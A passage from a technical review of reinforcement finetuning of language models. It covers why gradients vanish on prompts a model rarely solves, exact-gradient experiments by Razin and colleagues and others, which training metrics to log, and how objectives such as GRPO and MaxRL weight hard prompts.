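The limit applies to one prompt chosen in advance. Among 5,000 prompts that the model solves 26% of the time, about 250 would show ten failures by chance. However, the number of prompts with at least one success can distinguish a dataset of uniformly low success rates from one where success is almost impossible. If all 5,000 prompts had a success rate of 0.01, about 480 would show at least one success in ten rollouts, and if all had a rate of one in a million, probably none would. In a mixed dataset, this count would not identify which of the all-fail prompts the model was close to solving.

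The sampling conditions matter as much as the number of samples. A length limit can make a model fail repeatedly on a problem it could otherwise solve, so Qu and colleagues allowed up to 32,000 tokens per rollout when they selected hard problems. They found that problems that looked hard only because of truncation often caused little trouble in training, since the model learned to shorten its reasoning.

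A measured success rate of zero may also depend on how the grader scores the outputs. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming tasks on which no sampled program passed every test. Training first on the fraction of tests passed, and then on the all-or-nothing reward, eventually produced reliable solutions. Rescoring existing rollouts with a finer reward takes little compute and can show differences between rollouts that all score zero under the all-or-nothing reward.

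### The evidence from seven text-generation datasets

Razin and colleagues looked for vanishing gradients in seven datasets from GRUE, a benchmark for RFT of language models that Ramamurthy and colleagues published in 2023. They used PPO to finetune two small pretrained models, GPT-2 for DailyDialog and IMDB and T5-base for the other datasets. The reward came from a learned sentiment classifier for IMDB and from automatic measures of overlap with reference texts for the other datasets.

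Razin and colleagues took 5,000 random training inputs from each dataset, generated ten outputs per input and calculated the mean and standard deviation of each input's rewards. NarrativeQA and ToTTo contained many inputs with a standard deviation near zero and a low mean, and CommonGen had a noticeable number. As they had expected, the pretrained model often continued the text of these inputs instead of doing the task. Nearly all the IMDB inputs had either a larger standard deviation or a reward that was already high.

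They then correlated each input's initial reward standard deviation with the absolute change in its mean reward after finetuning. The table gives this correlation for RFT and SFT, and the average reward on the training inputs over five runs.

| Dataset and task | Correlation, RFT | Correlation, SFT | Reward before | After RFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA, questions about a text | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
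| ToTTo, describing a table | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| CommonGen, sentences from given concepts | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| IWSLT 2017, translation | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, summaries | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| DailyDialog, conversation | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| IMDB, positive film reviews | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

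On NarrativeQA, RFT did not change the average reward, while SFT more than quadrupled it. Under RFT, reward changed least on inputs whose rewards initially varied little, but under SFT the initial variation hardly mattered. On IMDB, initial variation correlates strongly with the change in reward for both methods, because most low-variation inputs already earned a high reward and had little room to change.

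Razin and colleagues also plotted the gap between RFT and SFT against the tenth percentile of the initial standard deviation in each dataset, leaving out inputs with a mean reward above 0.9. RFT did worse relative to SFT on datasets where this percentile was lower. The trend was similar for the first, fifth and fifteenth percentiles, and when they replaced PPO with NLPO, a variant for text generation. With NLPO, the correlations were 0.42 on NarrativeQA and 0.71 on IMDB.

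Razin and colleagues made three changes to the original benchmark that made the comparison fairer. For NarrativeQA, Ramamurthy and colleagues had used an SFT model trained on several question-answering datasets, so Razin and colleagues trained theirs on NarrativeQA alone. For IMDB, SFT had used only positive reviews while RFT used the whole training set, so they trained RFT on the same positive reviews. For CommonGen, they removed a repetition penalty from the reward. They kept the benchmark's default training settings, and later runs with other learning rates, temperatures and entropy bonuses did not close the gap on the three most affected datasets.

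### Why the pattern does not identify a cause

If ten generations for a NarrativeQA input all score near zero, good answers may be so rare that the expected gradient is negligible, or they may make up 1% of the outputs but seldom appear in PPO's samples. RFT would make little progress in either case, while SFT would succeed in both, because a reference answer removes the need to search and also produces a large gradient. The low correlation under SFT therefore shows that the model could learn these inputs, but not which obstacle limited RFT.

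Gradient estimates are likely to be worst on the same inputs whose measured standard deviation is near zero, and this confound kept Razin and colleagues from inferring a cause. Switching to NLPO could not separate insufficient exploration from optimisation failure because NLPO also learns from samples, so they turned to tasks where the gradient can be computed exactly.

Part of the correlations may come from random error in the average of ten rewards, which is proportional to the input's standard deviation. If training did nothing, two ten-generation averages would still differ by about 0.07 on average for an input with a standard deviation of 0.2, but would not differ for an input with no variation. The absolute change would then correlate with the initial standard deviation even though no input had improved. This could account for part of the 0.48 correlation on NarrativeQA, where RFT did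 not raise the average reward. Using the signed change, with fresh generations for the starting average, would avoid this artefact. The artefact does not affect the final rewards, and the gap between 0.10 and 0.49 is far too large to be sampling noise.

The comparison across datasets also has weaknesses. It has only seven points, and the datasets differ in task, model and reward scale as well as in reward variation. A gap of 0.1 may not mean the same thing in one overlap measure as in another. SFT also trains directly on the reference texts that the overlap measures use for scoring. This should help it most on datasets where the pretrained model's style is furthest from the references, which are likely to be the same datasets that have little reward variation.

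### The same ambiguity in recent runs

Larger models and 0/1 rewards have made it easier to count all-fail groups, but not to find their cause. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-Math-17K with 256 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. The share of all-fail groups peaked near 95% in the first 70 steps and later fluctuated around 20%, while the share of all-success groups rose to 40%. If every prompt had the same success rate, the early peak would correspond to a rate of about 0.6%. The same peak would appear if the model solved 5% of the prompts half the time and had no realistic chance on the others. More rollouts per prompt would help greatly in the first case but hardly at all in the second.

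Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, compared two versions of GRPO at many checkpoints and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-fail problems and relative test score. They take this as evidence that all-fail problems hold back training. But a model that is better at mathematics will fail completely on fewer problems and also score higher on a test, so a strong negative correlation would appear even if all-fail problems did no harm. Checkpoints from the same run also resemble one another, so they are not independent evidence.

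A replay experiment shows how unstable the label "unsolved" is. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a fixed set of 1,024 prompts. They then restarted from one checkpoint with the same data order and settings, changing only the random sampling of rollouts. They called a prompt solved if at least one of 64 rollouts was correct. In one continuation, an average of 120 training prompts went from unsolved to solved and 116 went from solved to unsolved. In the other, the averages were 118 and 103. Some of the losses may be real forgetting, but chance alone could produce many of the changes. If a model's success rate on a prompt is 0.01, 64 rollouts include at least one success 47% of the time, so two tests of the unchanged model would give different labels about half the time.

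The shape of the reward curve also cannot distinguish insufficient exploration from optimisation failure. Qu and colleagues trained a model on a single hard problem and often saw no reward until one chance success, after which learning was fast. This pattern suggests a search problem, but the exact-gradient calculation for the linear model also gives a long plateau and then a steep climb, with no search involved. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives a similar curve for tasks that need long chains of steps. During the plateau in that analysis, the occasional rewards come mainly from faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and the resulting updates are uninformative.

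### What to log

Counting all-fail and all-success groups separately requires no new measurements, because the run already has the rewards. A combined count can rise because the model has mastered easy prompts or because it has stopped solving hard ones.

Measuring pass@k, the probability that at least one of k rollouts is correct, requires extra sampling when k is large. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that early in the training of its trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. A correct answer with sound reasoning shows that the model's success rate is not exactly zero. But a high pass@k does not guarantee that training will go well. Aphale and Liu ran GRPO from five checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter coding model that differed only in how long SFT had lasted. Before GRPO, pass@64 was between 0.90 and 0.93 at every checkpoint, and the checkpoint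 with the longest SFT had the highest pass@1. During GRPO, that checkpoint did worst, with a peak pass@10 of 0.48 compared with 0.81 for the checkpoint with the shortest SFT.

Entropy predicted the ranking better. It fell from 0.227 to 0.120 as SFT lengthened, and its rank correlation with the peak result was 0.69 across checkpoints and random seeds. Lengthening SFT changes more than entropy, so the experiment does not isolate entropy as the cause. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model, entropy more than halved over the same range of SFT, but the results after GRPO hardly changed. Raising entropy does not necessarily help either. When Qu and colleagues added an entropy bonus on hard problems, entropy grew out of control and the model solved no more problems than before. Zhu and colleagues found higher entropy early in failed rollouts on prompts that the model later solved, but those prompts may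 have had higher success rates from the start.

The gradient norm needs the most care. Suppose an unbiased estimate averages n independent rollouts with a fixed baseline. Its squared length is then, on average:

‖g‖² + v/n

The squared norm of a gradient estimated from n rollouts averages ‖g‖² + v/n, where g is the expected gradient and v is the total variance of the estimate from one rollout. With few rollouts, the noise term v/n can dominate, so a large norm does not mean that there is much to learn. If the squared norm keeps halving whenever n doubles, it is mostly noise, and if it levels off, the remaining value is ‖g‖². The dot product of gradients computed from two separate sets of rollouts measures this more directly, because it averages ‖g‖² with no added noise term.

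*Drowning in Routine* (2026) defines the signal-to-noise ratio of a gradient estimate as the length of the average gradient divided by its overall standard deviation. As the ratio approaches zero, the expected improvement from a single update becomes negligible, according to *SPEED-RL* (2025). For the correct answer's logit in the softmax example, the ratio reaches 1 at about 100 rollouts when the success rate is 0.01, and at about a million when it is 0.000001. Gradient estimates in real models also need many rollouts. *GradAlign* (2026) measured how similar the gradients of different problems were in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then repeated the measurement with new rollouts. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.30 with 32 rollouts per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512.

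These gradients should come from the plain estimate, without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, because that division changes the average. Some methods also create a gradient where the rollouts alone would give none. Zhang and colleagues replace the observed success rate with (c + 1)/(n + 2), where c is the number of successes in n rollouts. Eight failures then give an estimate of 0.1 and a non-zero gradient for both the 1% prompt and the one-in-a-million prompt.

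| Quantity to log | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of all-fail and all-success groups, counted separately | A low all-fail share rules out missing successes as the main reason for a stall across the dataset | A high all-fail share fits rare success, truncated answers or a faulty grader |
| Successes in n rollouts from a fixed checkpoint | One sound success rules out a success rate of zero; n failures make a rate above about 3/n unlikely | Whether a prompt with no successes has a rate just below 3/n or far below it |
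| Gradient norm, or the dot product of two separate estimates, as rollouts increase | A clearly non-zero limit, comparable to that of prompts that are improving, rules out a vanishing gradient; a limit far below theirs rules out more rollouts as a sufficient remedy | Whether the objective or a numerical fault has distorted the limit; with no successes at any n, everything |
| Entropy of the model's outputs | High entropy over whole outputs rules out a near-deterministic model | Whether the varied outputs earn different rewards |
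| Share of truncated rollouts, and grader results on known correct and incorrect answers | Few truncations and few grading errors rule out an artificial zero | Every cause within the model or the training method |

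## Experiments in which the exact gradient can be computed

An experiment that uses the exact gradient can show whether a stall has a cause other than noisy estimates. Researchers ran such experiments on small problems before Razin and colleagues designed one for finetuning.

### A gridworld learner that still got stuck

In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to move around a five-by-five grid. It starts in the top left corner and chooses one of four moves on each square through a softmax. Going down leads to the best reward, and going right leads to a smaller one in another corner. Because the grid is small and its rules are known, they could calculate how often the current policy would visit each square and how much reward would follow each move. This gave them the exact gradient of the expected reward.

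About 25% of the random starting points still led to a suboptimal policy. Ahmed and colleagues then added an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over several actions, and reduced it gradually during training. With the bonus, none of the starting points led to a suboptimal policy.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that an entropy bonus can help in only two ways, by making the gradient estimates less noisy or by changing the shape of the objective. The exact gradient used in the gridworld has no noise, so by their argument the bonus helped by changing the shape of the objective. The usual explanation, that the bonus keeps the agent exploring, cannot account for the improvement because the exact gradient already takes every possible path into account.

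An improvement after adding an entropy bonus to an ordinary training run therefore neither proves that the run was exploring too little nor counts as evidence against it. When the gradient is estimated from samples, the bonus can help both exploration and optimisation.

Ahmed and colleagues took the parameters of a policy that had settled on the smaller reward and moved them a short distance in many random directions. None of the directions raised the expected reward, and the gradient was negligible. Along the straight line from these parameters to those of a good policy, the expected reward fell before it rose. When they added entropy to the objective, many directions increased it. Testing random directions works for models with a few hundred parameters, but in a large model it can easily miss the few directions that lead to an improvement.

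The benefit also depended on the task. On two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker, more random policies reached two to eight times the final reward of less random ones. On a third, HalfCheetah, randomness made little difference to the final reward. Ahmed and colleagues used sampled gradients in these runs, with a large batch to limit the noise.

It is unclear whether the stuck gridworld agents would ever have escaped. Mei and colleagues proved that softmax policy gradient with exact gradients eventually reaches the best policy, but their proof for problems with several states assumes that training episodes can start in any state. The gridworld agents always start in the same corner, so the proof does not cover them.

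### What an entropy bonus does to an exact gradient

A single choice between three actions shows how the bonus can help without any sampling. If the bonus has weight τ, the exact gradient on the logit of action a is:

π(a) · [r(a) − τ ln π(a) − Ṽ]

Here π(a) is the action's probability, r(a) is its reward, and Ṽ is the expected reward plus τ times the entropy. The term −τ ln π(a) is large for rare actions. The table uses the rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1 from Mei and colleagues' example, and a policy that has almost settled on the second-best action.

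| Reward | Probability | Exact gradient without bonus | Exact gradient with τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | +0.00010 | +0.00079 |
| 0.9 | 0.998 | +0.00070 | −0.00068 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | −0.00080 | −0.00011 |

Without the bonus, the action that already dominates gets the largest upward push from the gradient. Adding the bonus makes the push on the best action nearly eight times larger and lowers the dominant action's probability.

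However, the bonus changes which policy is best. The optimum becomes a softmax of the rewards divided by τ, which in this example gives the best action a probability of only 73%. Mei and colleagues therefore suggest training with the bonus first and then switching it off, and Ahmed and colleagues reduced theirs over time for a similar effect.

Mei and colleagues also proved that the bonus improves the long-run rate of learning. With the bonus, the shortfall in the combined objective shrinks exponentially in the number of steps t, whereas without it the shortfall in expected reward eventually shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/t. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) extended the exponential rate to some problems with continuous states and actions. An exponential rate can still be slow in practice,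 because in the proof by Mei and colleagues it depends on the probability of the least likely action, which may be tiny.

Mei and colleagues accept that entropy encourages exploration, but they call it a poor way to explore because it ignores what the learner is uncertain about.

### How slow exact gradients can be

Mei and colleagues ran the three-action example twice, using exact gradients and the same learning rate. The first run took more than 7,000 steps to escape the second-best action. When they swapped the starting probabilities of the best and second-best actions, the run got close to the optimum in only about 100 steps.

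Tasks with many steps can be far worse. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a problem with at most three actions in each state, and let the policy start with equal probabilities. Even with exact gradients, the number of steps needed to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07 is at least:

(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

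|S| is the number of states, η is the learning rate, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, so 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent must look.

The problem contains a chain of states, and the policy learns what to do in each one only after learning what to do in earlier ones. The number of steps a state takes is at least about the number taken by the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if the first state takes 1,000 steps, the third takes at least about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion.

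This problem shows that learning can be slow even with a uniform start, few actions and exact gradients. Li and colleagues built it to make learning as slow as possible, so it can't be used to predict the speed of a typical run. The result also doesn't transfer directly to RFT that treats a whole output as one action.

Natural policy gradient can use the same information much more efficiently, because it corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the model's probabilities. For a single softmax, this correction removes the factor π(a), so on the hard Canberra prompt the push on the correct logit would be 0.999 instead of 0.001. Li and colleagues suggest that this advantage helps to explain the practical success of PPO, which draws on natural policy gradient. However, a prompt whose gradient vanishes under ordinary policy gradient also has a vanishing gradient under PPO, so PPO does not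 remove the factor.

The number of possible outputs also matters. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) gives a softmax problem in which only one action earns a reward, and proves that the shortfall can stay at 0.9 or more for a number of steps proportional to the number of actions. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) contains the same kind of result. A language model has far more possible outputs than any training run has steps, but pretraining concentrates its probability on a small part of them, so the starting probability of a good output is more informative than the number of possible outputs.

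The closest precedent for the finetuning experiments is *Surrogate Objectives for Batch Policy Optimization in One-step Decision Making* (Chen, Gummadi and colleagues, 2019). They studied tasks in which the learner sees the reward of every action and so does not need to explore. They showed that the expected reward can still have plateaus and, in the worst case, exponentially many local optima. To avoid this, they replaced the expected reward with a convex objective, which has no inferior local optima.

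These studies did not involve a pretrained model that has to change its behaviour. Garg and colleagues had pointed out that pretraining on a slightly different task can leave a policy concentrated on bad actions. Razin and colleagues deliberately created such a situation, but spread the probability over several bad answers.

### The classification experiments

Razin and colleagues used classification because a classifier has few possible outputs. They ran the experiment on three datasets. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object. STS-B contains pairs of sentences with similarity scores from 0 to 5, and they rounded the scores to make six labels.

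| | MNIST | CIFAR10 | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Network with hidden layers of 250 and 100 units (ReLU) | ResNet18 | BERT-mini |
| Training inputs | 1,000, chosen at random | 10,000, chosen at random | Training set, not subsampled |
| Possible labels | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Pretraining labels per input | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Learning rate with Adam | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Learning rate with SGD | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

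The procedure has five steps:

1. Give each input its original label and enough random extra labels to reach the number in the table. Train a randomly initialised network on all of them for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), using cross-entropy and batches of 512. The network learns to divide its probability about equally among each input's pretraining labels.
2. Assign each input one correct label for finetuning. For 10% of the inputs, choose it from the labels that were absent in pretraining. For the other 90%, choose it from the pretraining labels.
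3. For RFT, set the reward to 1 for the correct label and −1 for every other label. Multiply each label's probability by its reward and add up the results. This sum is the expected reward, and differentiating it gives the exact gradient for that input.
4. For SFT, minimise the cross-entropy on the same correct label.
5. Finetune with each method for 5,000 epochs, again in batches of 512. Record the average reward, the reward standard deviation and the gradient norm separately for the 10% and the 90%.

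With 1,000 inputs, an epoch takes two updates, so finetuning involves about 10,000 updates on MNIST and about 100,000 on CIFAR10. The experiment takes little compute to repeat, since Razin and colleagues trained the MNIST network on a standard laptop and each of the others on a single V100 graphics card. They also published their code.

If pretraining divides the probability exactly equally, the starting values follow from the formulas for a single correct answer. The last row assumes a probability of 0.0001 for a label that was absent from pretraining.

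| Correct label at finetuning | Success rate | Expected reward | Reward standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in pretraining, MNIST or CIFAR10 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Seen in pretraining, STS-B | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.94 |
| Absent in pretraining | 0.0001 | −0.9998 | 0.02 |

The inputs in the last row are far from the near-deterministic case that earlier experiments studied. On MNIST, the model spreads its probability over five wrong labels, so the reward barely varies even though the entropy is about 1.61, compared with a maximum of 2.30 for ten labels.

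### The same direction with a different weight

RFT and SFT receive the same information in this experiment. SFT gets the correct label directly, while RFT gets the reward of every label, which reveals the correct one. Both methods start from the same kind of pretrained network, so the difference between them is the objective.

As in the linear model, the RFT gradient for each input is the SFT gradient multiplied by 2p, where p is the probability of the correct label. This holds for every parameter of these networks because both objectives depend on the parameters only through p. RFT and SFT therefore differ only in how much weight they give each input.

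At the start of finetuning on MNIST, this weight is 0.4 for an input whose correct label was seen in pretraining and 0.0002 for an input with a success rate of 0.0001. RFT therefore scales the first input's SFT gradient by a factor 2,000 times larger than the second's. Anyone who repeats the experiment can check it with an SFT run that multiplies each input's loss gradient by 2p and treats that weight as a constant when differentiating, which should reproduce the RFT run up to rounding.

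### What happened to the two groups

On all three datasets, RFT reached a high reward on the inputs whose correct label the model had seen in pretraining. On the other 10% it failed to reach a high reward within the 5,000 epochs. SFT quickly reached the maximum reward on both groups.

SFT found parameters that produce the correct labels, so the network can represent them and the labels of the difficult inputs are consistent enough to learn. A general fault in the data or the network would probably have affected SFT as well. RFT's success on the other 90% makes a fault in its reward or gradient code unlikely.

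Razin and colleagues conclude that RFT can be extremely slow on inputs with a small reward standard deviation, even under perfect exploration. This agrees with Theorem 1, their bound on the expected gradient. The theorem limits the gradient only at one moment, but the experiment also shows that in these networks the gradient did not grow fast enough to end the stall within 5,000 epochs.

An entropy bonus would probably make little difference at the start. On MNIST, suppose each of the five absent labels has a probability of 0.0001. With τ = 0.1, the bonus raises the gradient on the correct logit by 38%, from 0.00020 to 0.00028. It helped much more in the three-action example because the best action's reward was only 0.1 above the dominant action's, so a small bonus could outweigh the difference, which is 2 in the classification task. The bonus also raises the logits of the four absent labels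 that are wrong, and a language model has an enormous number of rare wrong outputs. When Razin and colleagues added entropy bonuses to ordinary sampled RFT on NarrativeQA, the average training reward fell from 0.101 to 0.080 or lower.

### What the controls exclude

Replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) tested whether the optimiser caused the stall. Adam rescales each parameter's update, so it might have interacted badly with the small gradients. But RFT did even worse on the difficult inputs with SGD. The stall therefore did not require Adam, which may have reduced it.

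The result with Adam still depends on the mixture of inputs. Once the model has learned the easier 90%, their gradients become small too, and Adam should start to enlarge both groups' remaining gradients. Finetuning on only the difficult 10% would show how much of the stall comes from competition with easier inputs. If the model learned those difficult inputs quickly with Adam but not with SGD, competition would be an important part of the explanation.

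Razin and colleagues also tried other learning rates to test whether RFT was taking steps that were too small. None noticeably improved performance on the difficult inputs, with either Adam or SGD. An untested schedule might still work, although a very high rate might have disrupted the easy inputs before it helped the difficult ones.

In the last control, Razin and colleagues tested whether the stall depended on a low starting reward. In the main experiment, the difficult inputs began with an expected reward close to −1, the lowest possible. The researchers changed the reward for a wrong label on these inputs from −1 to 0.5, so that the expected reward began at about 0.5. RFT still failed to raise it much, which shows that a stall does not require a low expected reward.

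This control also reduced the difference in reward between a correct and a wrong label from 2 to 0.5, which made the expected gradient on the difficult inputs four times smaller at the same success rate. Adding the same constant to all the rewards of an input would avoid this, but it would not change the exact gradient, so the whole run would be the same apart from rounding. The algebra supports the conclusion more strongly than the experiment does.

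### What perfect exploration leaves in place

Perfect exploration is a narrower condition than its name suggests. In reinforcement learning, exploring usually means finding out which actions are good. In the classification experiments, the training code has the reward of every label from the first step, but it uses these rewards only to compute the gradient of the expected reward. This gradient gives little weight to labels to which the model assigns low probability. Picking the label with the highest reward and training on it would instead be SFT.

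The stall therefore fits the definition of optimisation failure, since the information was available and the reward did not rise. Blaming the objective would be equally correct, because the factor of 2p comes from choosing to maximise the expected reward. Using exact gradients rules out only the explanation that the gradient estimates were too noisy, so it does not distinguish between these two descriptions.

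Perfect exploration also covers outputs but not inputs. Each update on MNIST uses 512 of the 1,000 inputs, with an exact gradient for each, so the selection of inputs still adds some randomness to both RFT and SFT. Inputs that never appear in training are a more serious problem. Mei and colleagues show that if training never starts from a certain state, and no other state leads to it, the exact gradient for that state is zero and its policy can remain bad forever. The equivalent for a language model is a kind of prompt that is missing from the training data, where training on other prompts doesn't improve the model's responses.

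An exact formula can still give a wrong result on a computer, because very small probabilities may round to zero, making the computed gradient zero too. None of the reported results suggests that this happened, but a replication can rule it out by logging the smallest probability and repeating a few updates at higher precision.

### From ten labels to a language model

The experiments show that a vanishing gradient is enough to cause a long stall, but not that it causes most stalls in large models. Establishing that would require knowing how often the expected gradient is negligible in large runs, and how often a run with a useful expected gradient fails because it samples too little. The BroRL experiment, in which a stalled model began improving again with more rollouts, is evidence that too little sampling can also stall a run.

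The gap between RFT and SFT also does not carry over directly to text. On NarrativeQA, SFT learned from reference answers that RFT was not given, so the gap there reflects differences in both objective and information. In the classification experiments, RFT had all the information and still stalled, so the objective alone can produce a large gap. These experiments do not show how much of the NarrativeQA gap is due to the objective.

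Short outputs remove sampling noise, but they also rule out partial progress. A classifier's answer is a single choice, so training cannot improve part of it. A written answer has many tokens and may have several correct versions. A model could first learn the right format or the first steps of a solution, and a reward that gives partial credit would encourage this. However, the correct outputs may be far less likely than any label in a classification task, which would lengthen the stall.

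The models were also small. The MNIST network has about 220,000 parameters, and ResNet18 and BERT-mini have about 11 million each. Razin and colleagues leave larger models and rewards learned from human feedback for further work. Theorem 1 is not limited to small models, but model size may affect how much learning on one prompt helps with another.

The artificial pretraining makes such help unlikely. An image of a 3 might have 3, 1, 4, 6 and 8 as its pretraining labels and 7 as its correct label in finetuning, while another image of a 3 may have a different correct label. The true digit is always one of the pretraining labels, so it is never the correct answer for a difficult input. The network has to memorise an arbitrary label for each of these inputs, and what it learns from one helps little with the next.

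Real tasks usually have more structure than the classification experiments. If a language model continues a question instead of answering it, learning to answer a few easy prompts could make it answer difficult ones too. The experiments would then overstate how long the difficult prompts remain stuck. They could understate it for prompts that require an unfamiliar skill, because the model may start with a far lower success rate on those and gain little from the easy prompts.

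It would be useful to repeat the classification runs with sampled labels. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.0001 and draws eight labels each time it sees the input. Over 5,000 epochs it would draw 40,000 labels for that input and, if the probability did not change, pick the correct one about four times. Comparing this run with the exact version would show how much sampling worsens the stall that occurs even with exact gradients. Training methods could also rank differently in the two versions.

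Sampling labels for the other 90% of inputs would be a useful comparison. On MNIST, their success rate starts at 0.2, so eight sampled labels include the correct one 83% of the time. The model would probably still learn these inputs. The ten-label task can therefore produce a vanishing gradient without a sampling problem, but a serious sampling problem is hard to produce in this task unless the gradient also vanishes.

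## Telling a poor objective from too few samples

In the classification experiments, RFT stalled on some inputs even with exact gradients. SFT learned the same labels with the same kind of network, so the stalls came from maximising the expected reward through a softmax. An ordinary run estimates its gradient from samples, so a stall there could come from the objective, too few samples, or both. Training with different objectives on the same number of rollouts helps to separate the two causes.

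### How each objective weights a prompt

When the reward is 0 or 1, the expected gradients of several training methods have the same form. Each prompt contributes:

w(p) · ∇p

Here p is the prompt's success rate, ∇p is its gradient, and w(p) is a weight that depends only on p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al.) uses this form to compare expected reward, GRPO, maximum likelihood and the paper's own method, MaxRL. The table gives the weights for a hard prompt and a moderately easy one.

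| Objective | w(p) | Weight at p = 0.001 | Weight at p = 0.3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward (REINFORCE, RLOO) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 31.6 | 2.2 | 14.5 |
| MaxRL, T = 16 | (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p | 15.9 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/p | 1,000 | 3.3 | 300 |

Maximum likelihood maximises log p, where p is the probability of a correct answer. When only one answer is correct, this is the SFT objective. In a simple softmax, the gradient with respect to the correct answer's logit is p(1 − p) for expected reward and 1 − p for maximum likelihood. Expected reward therefore gives a gradient of about 0.001 on the hard prompt (p = 0.001) and 0.21 on the easier one (p = 0.3), while maximum likelihood gives 0.999 and 0.7.

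MaxRL lies between maximising expected reward and maximising log p, where p is the probability that a rollout succeeds. Log p equals −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 and so on, and (1 − p)^k is the probability that k rollouts all fail. The gradient of log p is therefore the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. Maximising expected reward uses only the first term of this gradient, and MaxRL uses the first T terms.

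GRPO's weight rises again for prompts that the model nearly always solves. At a success rate of 0.999 it is back at 31.6, while the maximum-likelihood weight is about 1. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that this rise contributes to the loss of variety in GRPO-trained models when a dataset contains many easy prompts.

The GRPO row applies when the method divides by the exact standard deviation of the reward. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives the average weight for groups of any size. For 16 rollouts, the formula gives GRPO a weight of only 3.9 at a success rate of 0.001 and 2.1 at 0.3. With equal group sizes, MaxRL therefore weights the hard prompt about four times as heavily as GRPO does, although the table seems to show the opposite.

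### Dividing by the number of successes

The maximum-likelihood gradient, the gradient of log p, is the average score of the successful rollouts, where a rollout's score is the direction in parameter space that makes it more likely. MaxRL estimates this average by summing the scores of the successful rollouts in a group and dividing by the number of successes, K. REINFORCE divides the same sum by the total number of rollouts, N. With one success among 16 rollouts, MaxRL's gradient estimate is therefore 16 times as large as REINFORCE's.

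If a group contains no successes, MaxRL has nothing to average and makes no update, because the failures show only which answers were wrong. Averaged over many groups, the MaxRL update equals the maximum-likelihood gradient multiplied by the chance that a group contains a success, 1 − (1 − p)^N, which gives the weight in the table with T equal to N. At a success rate of 0.001, 1.6% of groups of 16 contain a success, so the weight is 1.6% of the maximum-likelihood weight of 1,000, or about 16. Reweighting cannot replace sampling, because the weight can never exceed N. At a success rate of one in a million, the weight for groups of 16 is still about 16, instead of a million.

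The version that Tajwar and colleagues train with also subtracts the average score of the whole group, which reduces noise. Each rollout's advantage is then its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by that mean. A single success among 16 rollouts has an advantage of 15, compared with 3.9 under GRPO and 0.94 without any division. They skip the subtraction in all-fail groups because doing so is simpler and worked better in their experiments. This changes the expected update slightly, so that T equals N − 1.

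Dividing by K makes it harder to test for too few samples by drawing more. Under REINFORCE or RLOO, a larger group reduces the noise and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Under MaxRL, it also moves the objective closer to maximum likelihood. GRPO has the same problem because its weight on very hard prompts is about √(N − 1) for N rollouts, which rises from 3.9 at N = 16 to 22.6 at N = 512. Better results with larger groups are clear evidence of a noise problem only if the expected gradient stayed the same.

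### Image classification with exact maximum likelihood

Tajwar and colleagues tested the methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because cross-entropy gives the exact maximum-likelihood gradient there. They trained a randomly initialised ResNet-50 to name the object in each photograph. The sampling methods drew classes from the model's output and gave a reward of 1 for the correct class and 0 for any other. The model's starting success rate was about 0.001.

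REINFORCE hardly improved, even with very many rollouts per image, while exact maximum likelihood (cross-entropy) improved steadily. MaxRL received the same kind of sparse successes as REINFORCE, but came close to cross-entropy with 1,024 or more rollouts. At the starting success rate, 64% of groups of 1,024 rollouts contain at least one success, so both REINFORCE and MaxRL had something to learn from. GRPO improved with more rollouts but stayed below MaxRL.

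Gradient measurements support the explanation that the expected-reward gradient was too small. After 1,500 training steps, the researchers estimated the gradient for each of 1,000 validation images using 131,072 rollouts per image. At a success rate of 0.001, that many rollouts contain about 131 successes, so noise should not hide a large gradient. Cross-entropy and MaxRL had their largest gradients on hard images, while GRPO had its largest on images of medium difficulty. REINFORCE had only very small gradients, and its success rates were all below 0.003.

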